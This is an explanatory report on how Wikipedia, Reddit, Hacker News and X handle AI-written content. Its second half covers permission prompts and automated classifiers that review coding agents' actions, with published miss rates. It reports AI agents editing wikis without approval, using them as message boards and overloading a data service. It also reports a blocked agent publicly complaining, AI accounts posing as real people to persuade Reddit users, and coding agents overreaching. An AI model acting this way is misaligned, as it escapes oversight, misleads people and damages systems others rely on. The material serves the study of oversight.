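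The cleanup volunteers also keep a guide to weaker signs of AI writing. Generated articles tend to call landscapes "breathtaking", overuse "moreover" and contain more dashes than most people type. Language models learned these habits from human writers, and some people still write this way, so the signs are better for choosing which articles to check than for deciding what to do with those articles.

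Checking the citations properly takes much longer. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes edit Wikipedia, reported in January 2026 on its students' new articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. Only about 7% of them cited sources that did not exist. In more than two-thirds, the sources were real but did not support what the article said. A reviewer can discover that only by finding and reading each source, which Chinese Wikipedia's editors seldom did with Zhemao's footnotes.

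#### The ban and its exceptions

On 20 March 2026 English Wikipedia went further and prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing, provided it adds no content, and they may use one to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. Under the policy, style alone does not justify punishing anyone, because some people naturally write like a language model.

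The ban lets reviewers remove generated text without first showing that it is wrong. They still have to establish that a model wrote it, which is harder when an author has edited the text carefully. With a clear ban, editors who want to follow the rules know before they write anything that they can't use generated text.

Software now supports the policy. Since December 2025 an edit filter has checked for possible AI text, and since September 2026 another has checked for citations that may have come from a chatbot. Later that month the English edition began warning people who paste in text that still contains hidden data from a major chatbot, and the other editions followed in October. Like Reddit's Post Guidance, the warning reaches people before they publish.

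### Agents that edit without permission

Wikipedia's rules for automated editing are much older than ChatGPT. The site has allowed bots since 2002, but their operators must disclose them, get the community's approval and supervise them. In early 2026 editors indefinitely blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which had been editing without approval. The agent then published complaints on a blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

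Its operator, technology executive Bryan Jacobs, called the ban an overreaction, according to Gizmodo. He objected to editors' attempts to shut the agent down and find out who was running it, and admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The editors had good reason to look for him, since he could have replaced the blocked account with a new one.

#### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

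TomWikiAssist's name made it easy to identify as a bot. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation described a larger and less visible case, involving agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length from the statement by Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer.

Nobody had sought approval for the agents, which had edited several of the foundation's wikis. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice pages that general readers do not see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation believes these edits were potentially malicious. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool that it hosts. The foundation found no evidence that agents had compromised its systems or data, or used its sites to coordinate with one another.

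The agents may have done more damage by reading than by writing. They made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which researchers and developers use to search the foundation's database of facts. The foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI's rogue agents possibly tied to data service disruption* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, attributes a stronger claim to the foundation than its statement makes, that the agents seemed to have triggered the disruption.

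In the Reuters report, an OpenAI spokesman said the company appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity. In a later statement, OpenAI did not accept the most serious part of the findings. RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its ongoing investigation had not established that its activity affected Wikimedia's service in May.

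#### Four days to find a scraper

The foundation's engineers had trouble working out what was happening even during the outage. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), their first diagnosis, on 7 May, was that a group of scrapers, programs that copy data in bulk, was overloading the service. They limited how many requests clients could make. Fewer requests then timed out, but the data kept falling further behind.

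Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) describes the rest, based on the engineers' review. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were answering from data more than 20 hours old. The engineers had based their first limits on a sample of one in 128 requests, and one scraper did not appear in that sample. Somebody found the scraper on 11 May by reading the logs, and the outage ended the same day. The limits had also affected legitimate users, and the engineers later lifted those limits.

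A sparse random sample can show what most of the traffic is like and still miss the one client causing a problem. If one request in 128 is sampled, a client that sent 100 unusually demanding queries would have about a 46% chance of not appearing. The engineers do not name OpenAI in their review, and Wikimedia has not said whether the scraper they missed was an OpenAI agent.

#### How long it went unnoticed

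News reports do not date the agents' edits, so it is unclear how long the edits went unnoticed. If the agents did add to the load in May, almost five months passed before the foundation publicly connected them with it. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* that Deckelmann's team began investigating after reading reports of similar behaviour elsewhere, and that she was concerned about how much effort it took to trace the activity to anyone. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' conduct, but Wikimedia has not said whether it was one of them.

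The volunteers who patrol Wikipedia had little chance of noticing the agents. Patrollers watch articles, and sandboxes exist so that people can make strange edits harmlessly. A program that only reads pages doesn't appear on the recent changes list. The agents were mostly active where a human vandal would have had no audience, so few people were watching.

The problem was worse on a largely dormant German programming wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to it over about two months before moderators began deleting the pages in June. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had used wikis as message boards and that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

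The foundation wants AI companies, at a minimum, to make their systems easy to identify so that website owners can choose how to deal with them. Wikipedia's bot policy already assumes that bots can be identified. The policy works when operators come forward, as they have for two decades because they wanted the community's trust, but an operator who doesn't know that its agents are editing Wikipedia can't ask for permission.

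### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

AI accounts on Reddit have argued with people who thought they were talking to another person. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used such accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, where someone who posts an opinion can award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could persuade people. They did not tell the members or the moderators, although the community forbids undisclosed AI content.

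They tested three ways of writing the comments. In one, the model saw only the post. In another, it also received a guess at the author's age, sex, politics and similar traits, which a second model had made from the author's earlier posts. For the third, the researchers trained a model on comments that had earned deltas in the past. Their draft paper gives these results:

| Comments written by | Share that earned a delta |
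|---|---|
| AI, with a guess at the author's traits | 18% |
| AI, with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on earlier successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary members | 3% |

These figures overstate how much better the model argued. The average for ordinary members includes many hasty remarks, while the researchers reviewed every AI comment before posting it. The AI accounts also used false identities, which gave them an advantage because an honest person seldom has exactly the life story that a discussion calls for. One claimed to be a counsellor who worked with abuse victims, another a survivor of rape, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

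According to the draft, no member suggested that AI might have written these comments. Some may have had doubts and kept quiet, since the community's rules discourage members from publicly accusing one another of bad faith. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, after collecting the data. The moderators then informed members on 26 April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company's systems had detected many of the accounts, but enough remained for the researchers to finish the experiment.

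The community's moderators look for and remove comments that are rude, or that agree with the original post when they should challenge it. The AI comments were dishonest about who was writing, but nobody could see that from the text. They were civil and made relevant arguments, so members had little reason to report them, and a moderator who did read one would probably have approved it.

The university's ethics committee formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the study. Many members were angry that the researchers had experimented on them without consent. The moderators now know that such accounts can go undetected, but they still have no reliable way to find new ones.

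### What Reddit's moderators do about AI

Other Reddit moderators have similar doubts about how much they catch. Travis Lloyd, Joseph Reagle and Mor Naaman took the title of their 2025 interview study, *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, from one of the 15 moderators they spoke to. The moderators had practical reasons for restricting AI content, such as its inaccuracy and volume, but also thought such content went against what their communities were for. For example, people who ask strangers for advice usually want to hear from someone who has had the same problem.

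The moderators had no reliable detection tool, so they relied on rules of thumb that were slow to apply and often wrong. A moderator can compare a suspicious phrase with the author's earlier posts, for example, but doing so for every fluent comment would take too long. Wrong guesses also do harm, because a member who has spent an hour on an answer may reasonably be insulted when a moderator removes it as machine-written.

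The moderators still found that rules helped. Discussing with members which uses of AI were acceptable limited the disruption somewhat, even though the moderators could not detect every violation. Similarly, posted rules improved newcomers' behaviour in the r/science experiment. The moderators' experience also suggests that much AI text comes from people who see nothing wrong with it and will stop if asked, unlike the Zurich researchers, who knew the rule and broke it anyway.

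Lloyd, Naaman and colleagues also collected the rules of more than 300,000 Reddit communities. The number of communities with a rule about AI more than doubled in the little over a year to November 2024, though they remained a small minority. These rules were more common in large communities and art communities, and they often concerned images. Emotional support communities were less likely to have them, although a member's made-up experience could do particular harm there.

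### The ban on Hacker News

Hacker News did not allow AI-generated comments long before it had a written rule against them. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, dang wrote that the site had never allowed them and that this followed from the existing guidelines. The March 2026 guideline made the ban explicit. It covers AI-edited comments as well as AI-generated ones, because the site is for conversation between people.

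This rule is stricter than Wikipedia's policy, which lets editors use a model to correct their grammar. Wikipedia's readers mainly need an article to be accurate and well sourced, and most of them never learn who wrote it. People on Hacker News are talking to one another, so a correct and well-phrased comment can still disappoint them if no person wrote it. The Hacker News rule disadvantages people who struggle to write in English and had been using AI to tidy their sentences.

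The moderators admit that the ban is hard to enforce. A three-sentence comment has no footnotes to check and may be too short to judge by its style. Members often accuse one another of using AI, and a false accusation can derail a discussion more than the comment would have. The guidelines have long asked people to email the moderators about suspected abuse instead of insinuating it publicly. dang planned to add a menu of reasons for flags, but readers who choose "AI-generated" would still be guessing.

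### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, takes almost the opposite approach. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. Since July 2025, X has also let developers enter AI programs that write notes. Before a program can contribute, it must write notes that score well in tests. X labels the programs' notes as AI-written, and only people may rate them. These notes must meet the same standard as notes written by people before the public sees them.

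X does not simply count votes, because the larger political side could then decide what everyone sees. It requires agreement between raters who usually disagree. Each rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful", and the core of the published method predicts it with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ adjusts for how generous or strict a rater is compared with most. fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion, which often resembles left and right. The software works out each rater's position from how they have rated other notes, without X asking about their politics. When a rater and a note are on the same side, fᵤ × fₙ is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating.

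The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for partisan support. The software chooses all these numbers together to bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, while penalizing large values. It penalizes iₙ more heavily than the opinion scale, so it credits a note with general helpfulness only when shared opinions do not explain the note's ratings. In the basic version, X shows a note if iₙ reaches about 0.40. The full system has further checks.

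In an invented example, 90 raters have fᵤ = 1 and 10 have fᵤ = −1. For simplicity, μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for every rater, and there is no penalty.

| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Overall average | fₙ | iₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

Note A has the higher average because the larger side finds it helpful. Note B has a lower average, but X shows it because both sides find it helpful. The same rule would make it harder for a faction to capture the system, because recruiting more like-minded people adds little to iₙ. Hacker News does not adjust its flags in this way.

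#### How the AI notes performed

Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker tested an AI note writer on X itself in a study released in 2026. The AI searched the web and examined images and videos as well as text, and wrote about 1,600 notes over three months. Li and Bakker used more than 100,000 ratings to compare these with about 1,300 notes that people had written on the same posts.

Raters with different political views gave the AI notes better ratings than the human ones. Human and AI notes often appeared at different times and reached different raters, which could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers also looked only at raters who had judged every note on a post. These raters also rated the AI notes higher. X gave AI a larger role in February 2026, when it began a trial in which AI drafts a note at a contributor's request, and contributors then rate the draft and help improve it.

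The results are good evidence that people who disagree politically find AI notes helpful, but weaker evidence that the notes are accurate, because a rater may judge a note by how clear and well sourced it looks. In a 2025 paper, Li, Bakker and several members of the Community Notes team warned that polished but misleading notes might win approval, and that large numbers of AI notes could overwhelm the raters or discourage people from writing their own.

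X can accept AI writing more safely than Wikipedia because it hides notes by default. The public never sees an AI note that nobody rates, whereas an AI-written Wikipedia article that nobody checks usually stays up. A note is also much easier to check than an article, since it makes one or two claims and links to the evidence. The drawback of hiding notes by default is that roughly nine in ten never appear, and a false post can spread widely while raters are still reaching agreement.

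### Cheap writing and expensive checking

Wikipedia and Reddit developed when writing something plausible usually took longer than checking it. Suppose a person spends ten hours writing an article with 20 references, and a reviewer spends two hours comparing it with its sources. One reviewer can keep up with five such authors. If a chatbot produces a similar article in two minutes, someone using it for an hour can submit 30 articles, which need 60 hours of checking.

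Long, well-formatted articles also used to deserve some trust from reviewers, because a person who had spent ten hours writing one probably cared about the subject and might stay to improve it. Successful hoaxes showed that length and formatting were never a perfect guide, but a language model can now produce both with almost no effort from the user.

Quick checks save only part of the reviewing time. Suppose that 7% of the 30 articles cite a source that does not exist, as in Wiki Education's sample, and that a reviewer can spot those at once. The reviewer can remove about two articles, but the other 28 still take 56 hours to check. A ban saves much more time if reviewers can recognize AI-written articles and remove them without checking every claim. Otherwise, they still have 56 hours of work. Community Notes spreads the checking over many people, but each rating still takes someone's time,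 and AI can produce notes faster than volunteers can read them.

The people who check AI output rarely benefit from it. The Wikimedia Foundation says its volunteers and security staff have to detect and undo what agents do. It also reported in 2025 that bot traffic had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, notes that senators from both parties have suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. Liability would give the companies a financial reason to do more of the checking themselves, though a small site would still have to notice the damage and trace it to the right company.

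Checking what agents did afterwards is expensive, even for the company that ran them. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for signs of unintended activity by its agents, according to Bot Mutiny. A year at that rate would cost over $180 million, nearly as much as the Wikimedia Foundation's income for fiscal 2025.

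## Permission prompts and automated review in coding agents

Searching through records of agents' past actions takes a lot of work, so the makers of coding agents also check actions before they happen. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users originally did most of these checks, but a classifier now does most of them. Anthropic has published figures on both arrangements.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. Under the original arrangement, the agent can read the project's files but has to ask before it edits one or runs a command. The developer then approves or rejects the proposed action. Wikipedia's Pending Changes also holds edits for review before publication, but here the only reviewer is the person waiting for the work.

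### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. But at 20 seconds a request, that reviewer would read for about five and a half hours to find one dangerous command, and for most people approval fatigue sets in long before then.

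*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners about permission requests, followed by a survey of 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. Only 48% of those who answered the survey's questions on permissions said they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share may be higher because people may not notice or admit this. However, about three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

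Reading a permission request carefully does not help much if the request does not explain what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

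By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Others had written standing rules that approved any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as approving everything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A prompt that is too annoying can therefore protect people less than a more lenient check they would keep.

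#### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

General carelessness does not explain why developers approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of that half, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

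Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete a database or send out a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so many would have trouble discovering such actions later.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it was probably not just that heavy users hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. The data are self-reported and the sample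 was not representative of developers in general, but the results give little reason to expect that warnings alone would get developers to review actions closely.

### How auto mode works

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with automated triage:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, and actions that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code to run.
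2. Edits to files inside the project also go through, because developers can review them later and restore an earlier version.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block an action if in doubt.
4. If the filter marks an action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and either clears the action or blocks it.
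5. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code brings in the user. If no user is available, it stops.

The second step follows the same reasoning as Wikipedia's open editing. The fourth step saves computing time because the slow check runs only on what the fast check flags.

In a typical case, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a project). The agent finds some on a shared server and tries to delete them. Auto mode should block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent can then propose something narrower. As with Reddit's Post Guidance, a false alarm does fairly little harm when the refusal comes with a reason. The agent usually just has to try again, without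 interrupting the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic's engineers did not want a persuasive but mistaken justification to influence the decision. When they included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions. When they also removed the user's messages, it missed fewer of these cases but blocked more things users had plainly requested.

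### What the filters catch

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases of overreach, in which an agent tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly marked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter and slow check | 0.4% | 17% |

In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 actions are overreaching. The fast filter alone would stop about 93 of these, along with almost 8,500 harmless actions. The fast filter and slow check together would stop 83, along with about 400 harmless ones. Adding the slow check therefore avoids about 8,100 false alarms but lets through about 10 more overreaching actions.

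These misses matter more than ClueBot NG's, because a command that auto mode wrongly allows runs immediately and there may be nobody watching.

The 17% is also uncertain. It amounts to about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, just as studies of Wikipedia exclude undiscovered hoaxes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing that found a miss rate as high as 81%, with more than a third of the actions outside the classifier's scope.

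In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history. The request is related to the action but does not clearly authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

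In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all the checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approved every action. Whether it is an improvement overall depends heavily on how many users are in the second group, and the company's next study provides some evidence about that.

### A test with 1,053 people

For the August 2026 study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode.

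The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, from which the other numbers follow:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so an inattentive person adds little protection as a second check.

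Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who clicked through requests fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

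Even early in a session, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue is not the main problem in these results. Some testers may have approved requests from the start without reading them, and others may not have understood the commands. Giving people fewer prompts would help with fatigue but would not teach them what a command does.

#### How far to trust the comparison

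Anthropic ran the study on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than those who don't.

The testers also had little reason to care what happened to the code. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably look harder at a command to delete it. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to tell which effect was larger, but moderately better human performance would not close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

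The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode probably didn't score well by blocking too much, since its rate of false alarms was low in the March tests. But Anthropic did not report how often auto mode or the testers wrongly blocked harmless commands in this study.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the problem of testers working on someone else's code, but the users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where mistakes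 may be more likely and more harmful. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm. The figures are therefore consistent with auto mode being safer, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent comparison with a different result. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

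| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model allows some actions and sends the rest to the person | 10 | 54% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

People did far better here than in Anthropic's study, probably in part because they saw only 18 requests, all in plain language. Some of the overreach was also obvious, such as a public post saying that the user was travelling. Other overreach was mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of those asked to approve every action allowed.

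The model in the second arrangement sent all seven overreaching actions to the person, so somebody approved every one that went ahead. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the classifier normally blocks an action itself without asking the user.

Rules set in advance did not help either, because people mostly chose to decide later. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so not everyone was randomly assigned to an arrangement.

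On this evidence, auto mode is better than a typical user at stopping clearly dangerous commands. Neither study tested an expert reviewing a few important commands on a system they knew well. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. That advice fits the company's findings if such changes are rare enough for the user to read each one. By December 2026 auto mode was the default for new sessions in the terminal, but it still would not approve a few actions on its own, such as deleting critical folders.

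### Where attention does most good

Users reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work, so they evidently pay some attention to plans.

Users may find a plan easier to judge than a single command because it is in ordinary language, arrives before the agent has done much work, and concerns what they want, which they already know. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common permission prompts show only a raw command on a single line and give the reviewer the least information. Sometimes even full detail about the command would not be enough, because the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere in the task, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out.

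Developers also intervene mostly over problems that a plan can reveal. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

However, the 39% measures how often people disagree with the agent, not how many harmful plans they detect. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. An acceptable plan can also lead to a harmful command. For example, a user might reasonably approve a plan to "remove unused files", but the agent could misjudge which files are unused and delete ones that are needed.

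People may also defer to the agent on larger questions. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. When they had to make a judgment call, 86% of the time they chose the option the agent favoured. That option was picked at random, so the agent's advice probably swayed many of them. People who review plans may therefore need to form an opinion before reading the agent's recommendation.

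#### Spending a limited supply of attention

Even at a company that builds agents, people cannot read everything the agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all of their agents' output. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

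*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system can become less safe by asking for help more often, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose, using the rates from Anthropic's experiment, that a reviewer stops 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 requests of the day and 5% of those that come later. If a system sends 40 requests, which include seven of 10 dangerous actions, the reviewer stops 1.2 on average. If it sends 500 requests, which include all 10 spread evenly through the day, the reviewer stops only about 0.6.

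The second system has a higher nominal catch rate, but the first prevents twice as much harm. Both results are poor, which is a reason to block the clearest dangers automatically and reserve human review for cases where a person's judgment can help.

### Automated review at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced a similar system, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox with limited file access and no network access. Before Codex can act outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow the action, considering what the user asked for and how much harm the action could do.

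Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three, and would have been much less likely to read them.

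In tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This is good evidence that it seldom blocks requests that users would approve, but poor evidence of safety, because if those users were approving requests without reading them, Auto-review may have repeated their mistakes. Auto-review also does not check what Codex does inside the sandbox, and OpenAI warns users not to treat it as a guarantee of security.

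OpenAI also checks finished work, using the automated code reviewer that favours precision over catch rate. It comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. The comments that lead to changes are probably useful, but some of the ignored ones may also be right. In her talk, Trębacz described dismissing some comments on her own code, then finding after an hour's investigation that the reviewer had been right.

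That hour shows that automated review still takes human effort, because a correct warning is useful only if someone takes the time to understand it. Trębacz also reported that people at OpenAI were beginning to rely on the reviewer and might assume that code was safe if the reviewer raised no objection. If they then read the code less carefully, they lose some of the protection the reviewer adds.

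### Disagreement as a reason to ask a person

A system that can bring only a few cases to a person has to choose which ones. It could use disagreement as a signal, as Venire, the tool for Reddit's moderators, does. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested a version that relies on language models.

Researchers gave the same model five sets of instructions, each with a different priority: preventing harm, considering the context, following community norms, protecting free expression or applying the law. Each version read a comment, decided whether to keep or remove it, and explained why. The researchers measured how similar the five explanations were in meaning, and counted the verdicts as the same if at least four of the five versions agreed.

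They tried this on 1,000 English comments from a collection of possible hate speech, each rated by several people. The last column shows how much the raters disagreed, from 0 to 1.

| Models' reasons | Models' verdicts | Comments | Average disagreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |

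People disagreed most about comments on which the models gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. One such comment said that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything. All five versions mentioned the degrading language and the political context, but some gave more weight to the harm and others to free expression. More computing would not settle how to weigh the two, because that depends on what the community values.

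Comparing the models' reasons as well as their verdicts singles out far fewer comments. The models' verdicts differed on 762 of the 1,000 comments, far too many to send to people if time is short, but the models gave similar reasons on only 127 of those.

Wawer and Chudziak then used the method to find the quarter of comments that people disagreed on most. It scored 0.59 on F1, which combines precision and catch rate and has a maximum of 1. Counting only the five versions' votes scored 0.50, and sending every comment to a person would score 0.40. The method is therefore useful but far from precise. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers gave all five versions the same instructions, so asking a model the same question several times is not enough.

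Wawer and Chudziak expected the comments safest to leave to a program to be those on which five versions of one model gave the same verdict for similar reasons. But people disagreed about these more than about comments on which the versions gave the same verdict for different reasons. There were only 41 of them, so this may be chance. The versions may also sometimes agree because they share a blind spot.

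The study did not test whether sending these cases to people led to better decisions. It also did not involve agents' actions, where the main concern is often whether a command will do damage, not whether reasonable people would disagree about it. Disagreement between versions of a model will not reveal a danger that every version overlooks.

One kind of disagreement already occurs in Claude Code, when the fast filter flags an action and the slow check clears it. Sending all of these cases to the user would not work, because in the example with 100,000 actions there would be about 8,100 of them, and only about 10 would be overreaching. The user would soon be as tired as before.

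A more selective signal might help with the misses that Anthropic found hardest to fix, where the classifier recognises the danger but misjudges whether the user agreed to it. Several versions of a classifier might all recognise that a command would overwrite shared code, yet differ on whether "clean up the PR" authorises it. The user can settle that in a few seconds without technical analysis, because the question is what they meant. Nobody has yet shown that this would work for coding agents, but in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to stop and check when instructions were ambiguous.

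## How AI agents differ from human contributors

Volunteer moderation depends on contributors valuing their accounts, remembering being corrected and making different mistakes from whoever checks their work. These things are usually true of people but not reliably true of AI agents, so a method that works on Wikipedia's editors may fail on agents. Agents are easier to oversee in other ways, for example because their operators can record everything they do.

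### Accounts, reputations and bans

A ban takes an account away from a person with a reputation to lose, but it barely affects an agent. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's behaviour on the agent forum Moltbook as the product of a model, the site's instruction files and a prompt written by the agent's user. All three remain after a site closes the agent's account, so the user can open another account and restart the same agent, as the man behind TomWikiAssist could have done after Wikipedia blocked it.

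Tracing an agent to a person can also be difficult. On Moltbook, a link to a human operator is optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). In the data for *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), only 35% of about 148,000 agents were linked to an owner's account on the social network X.

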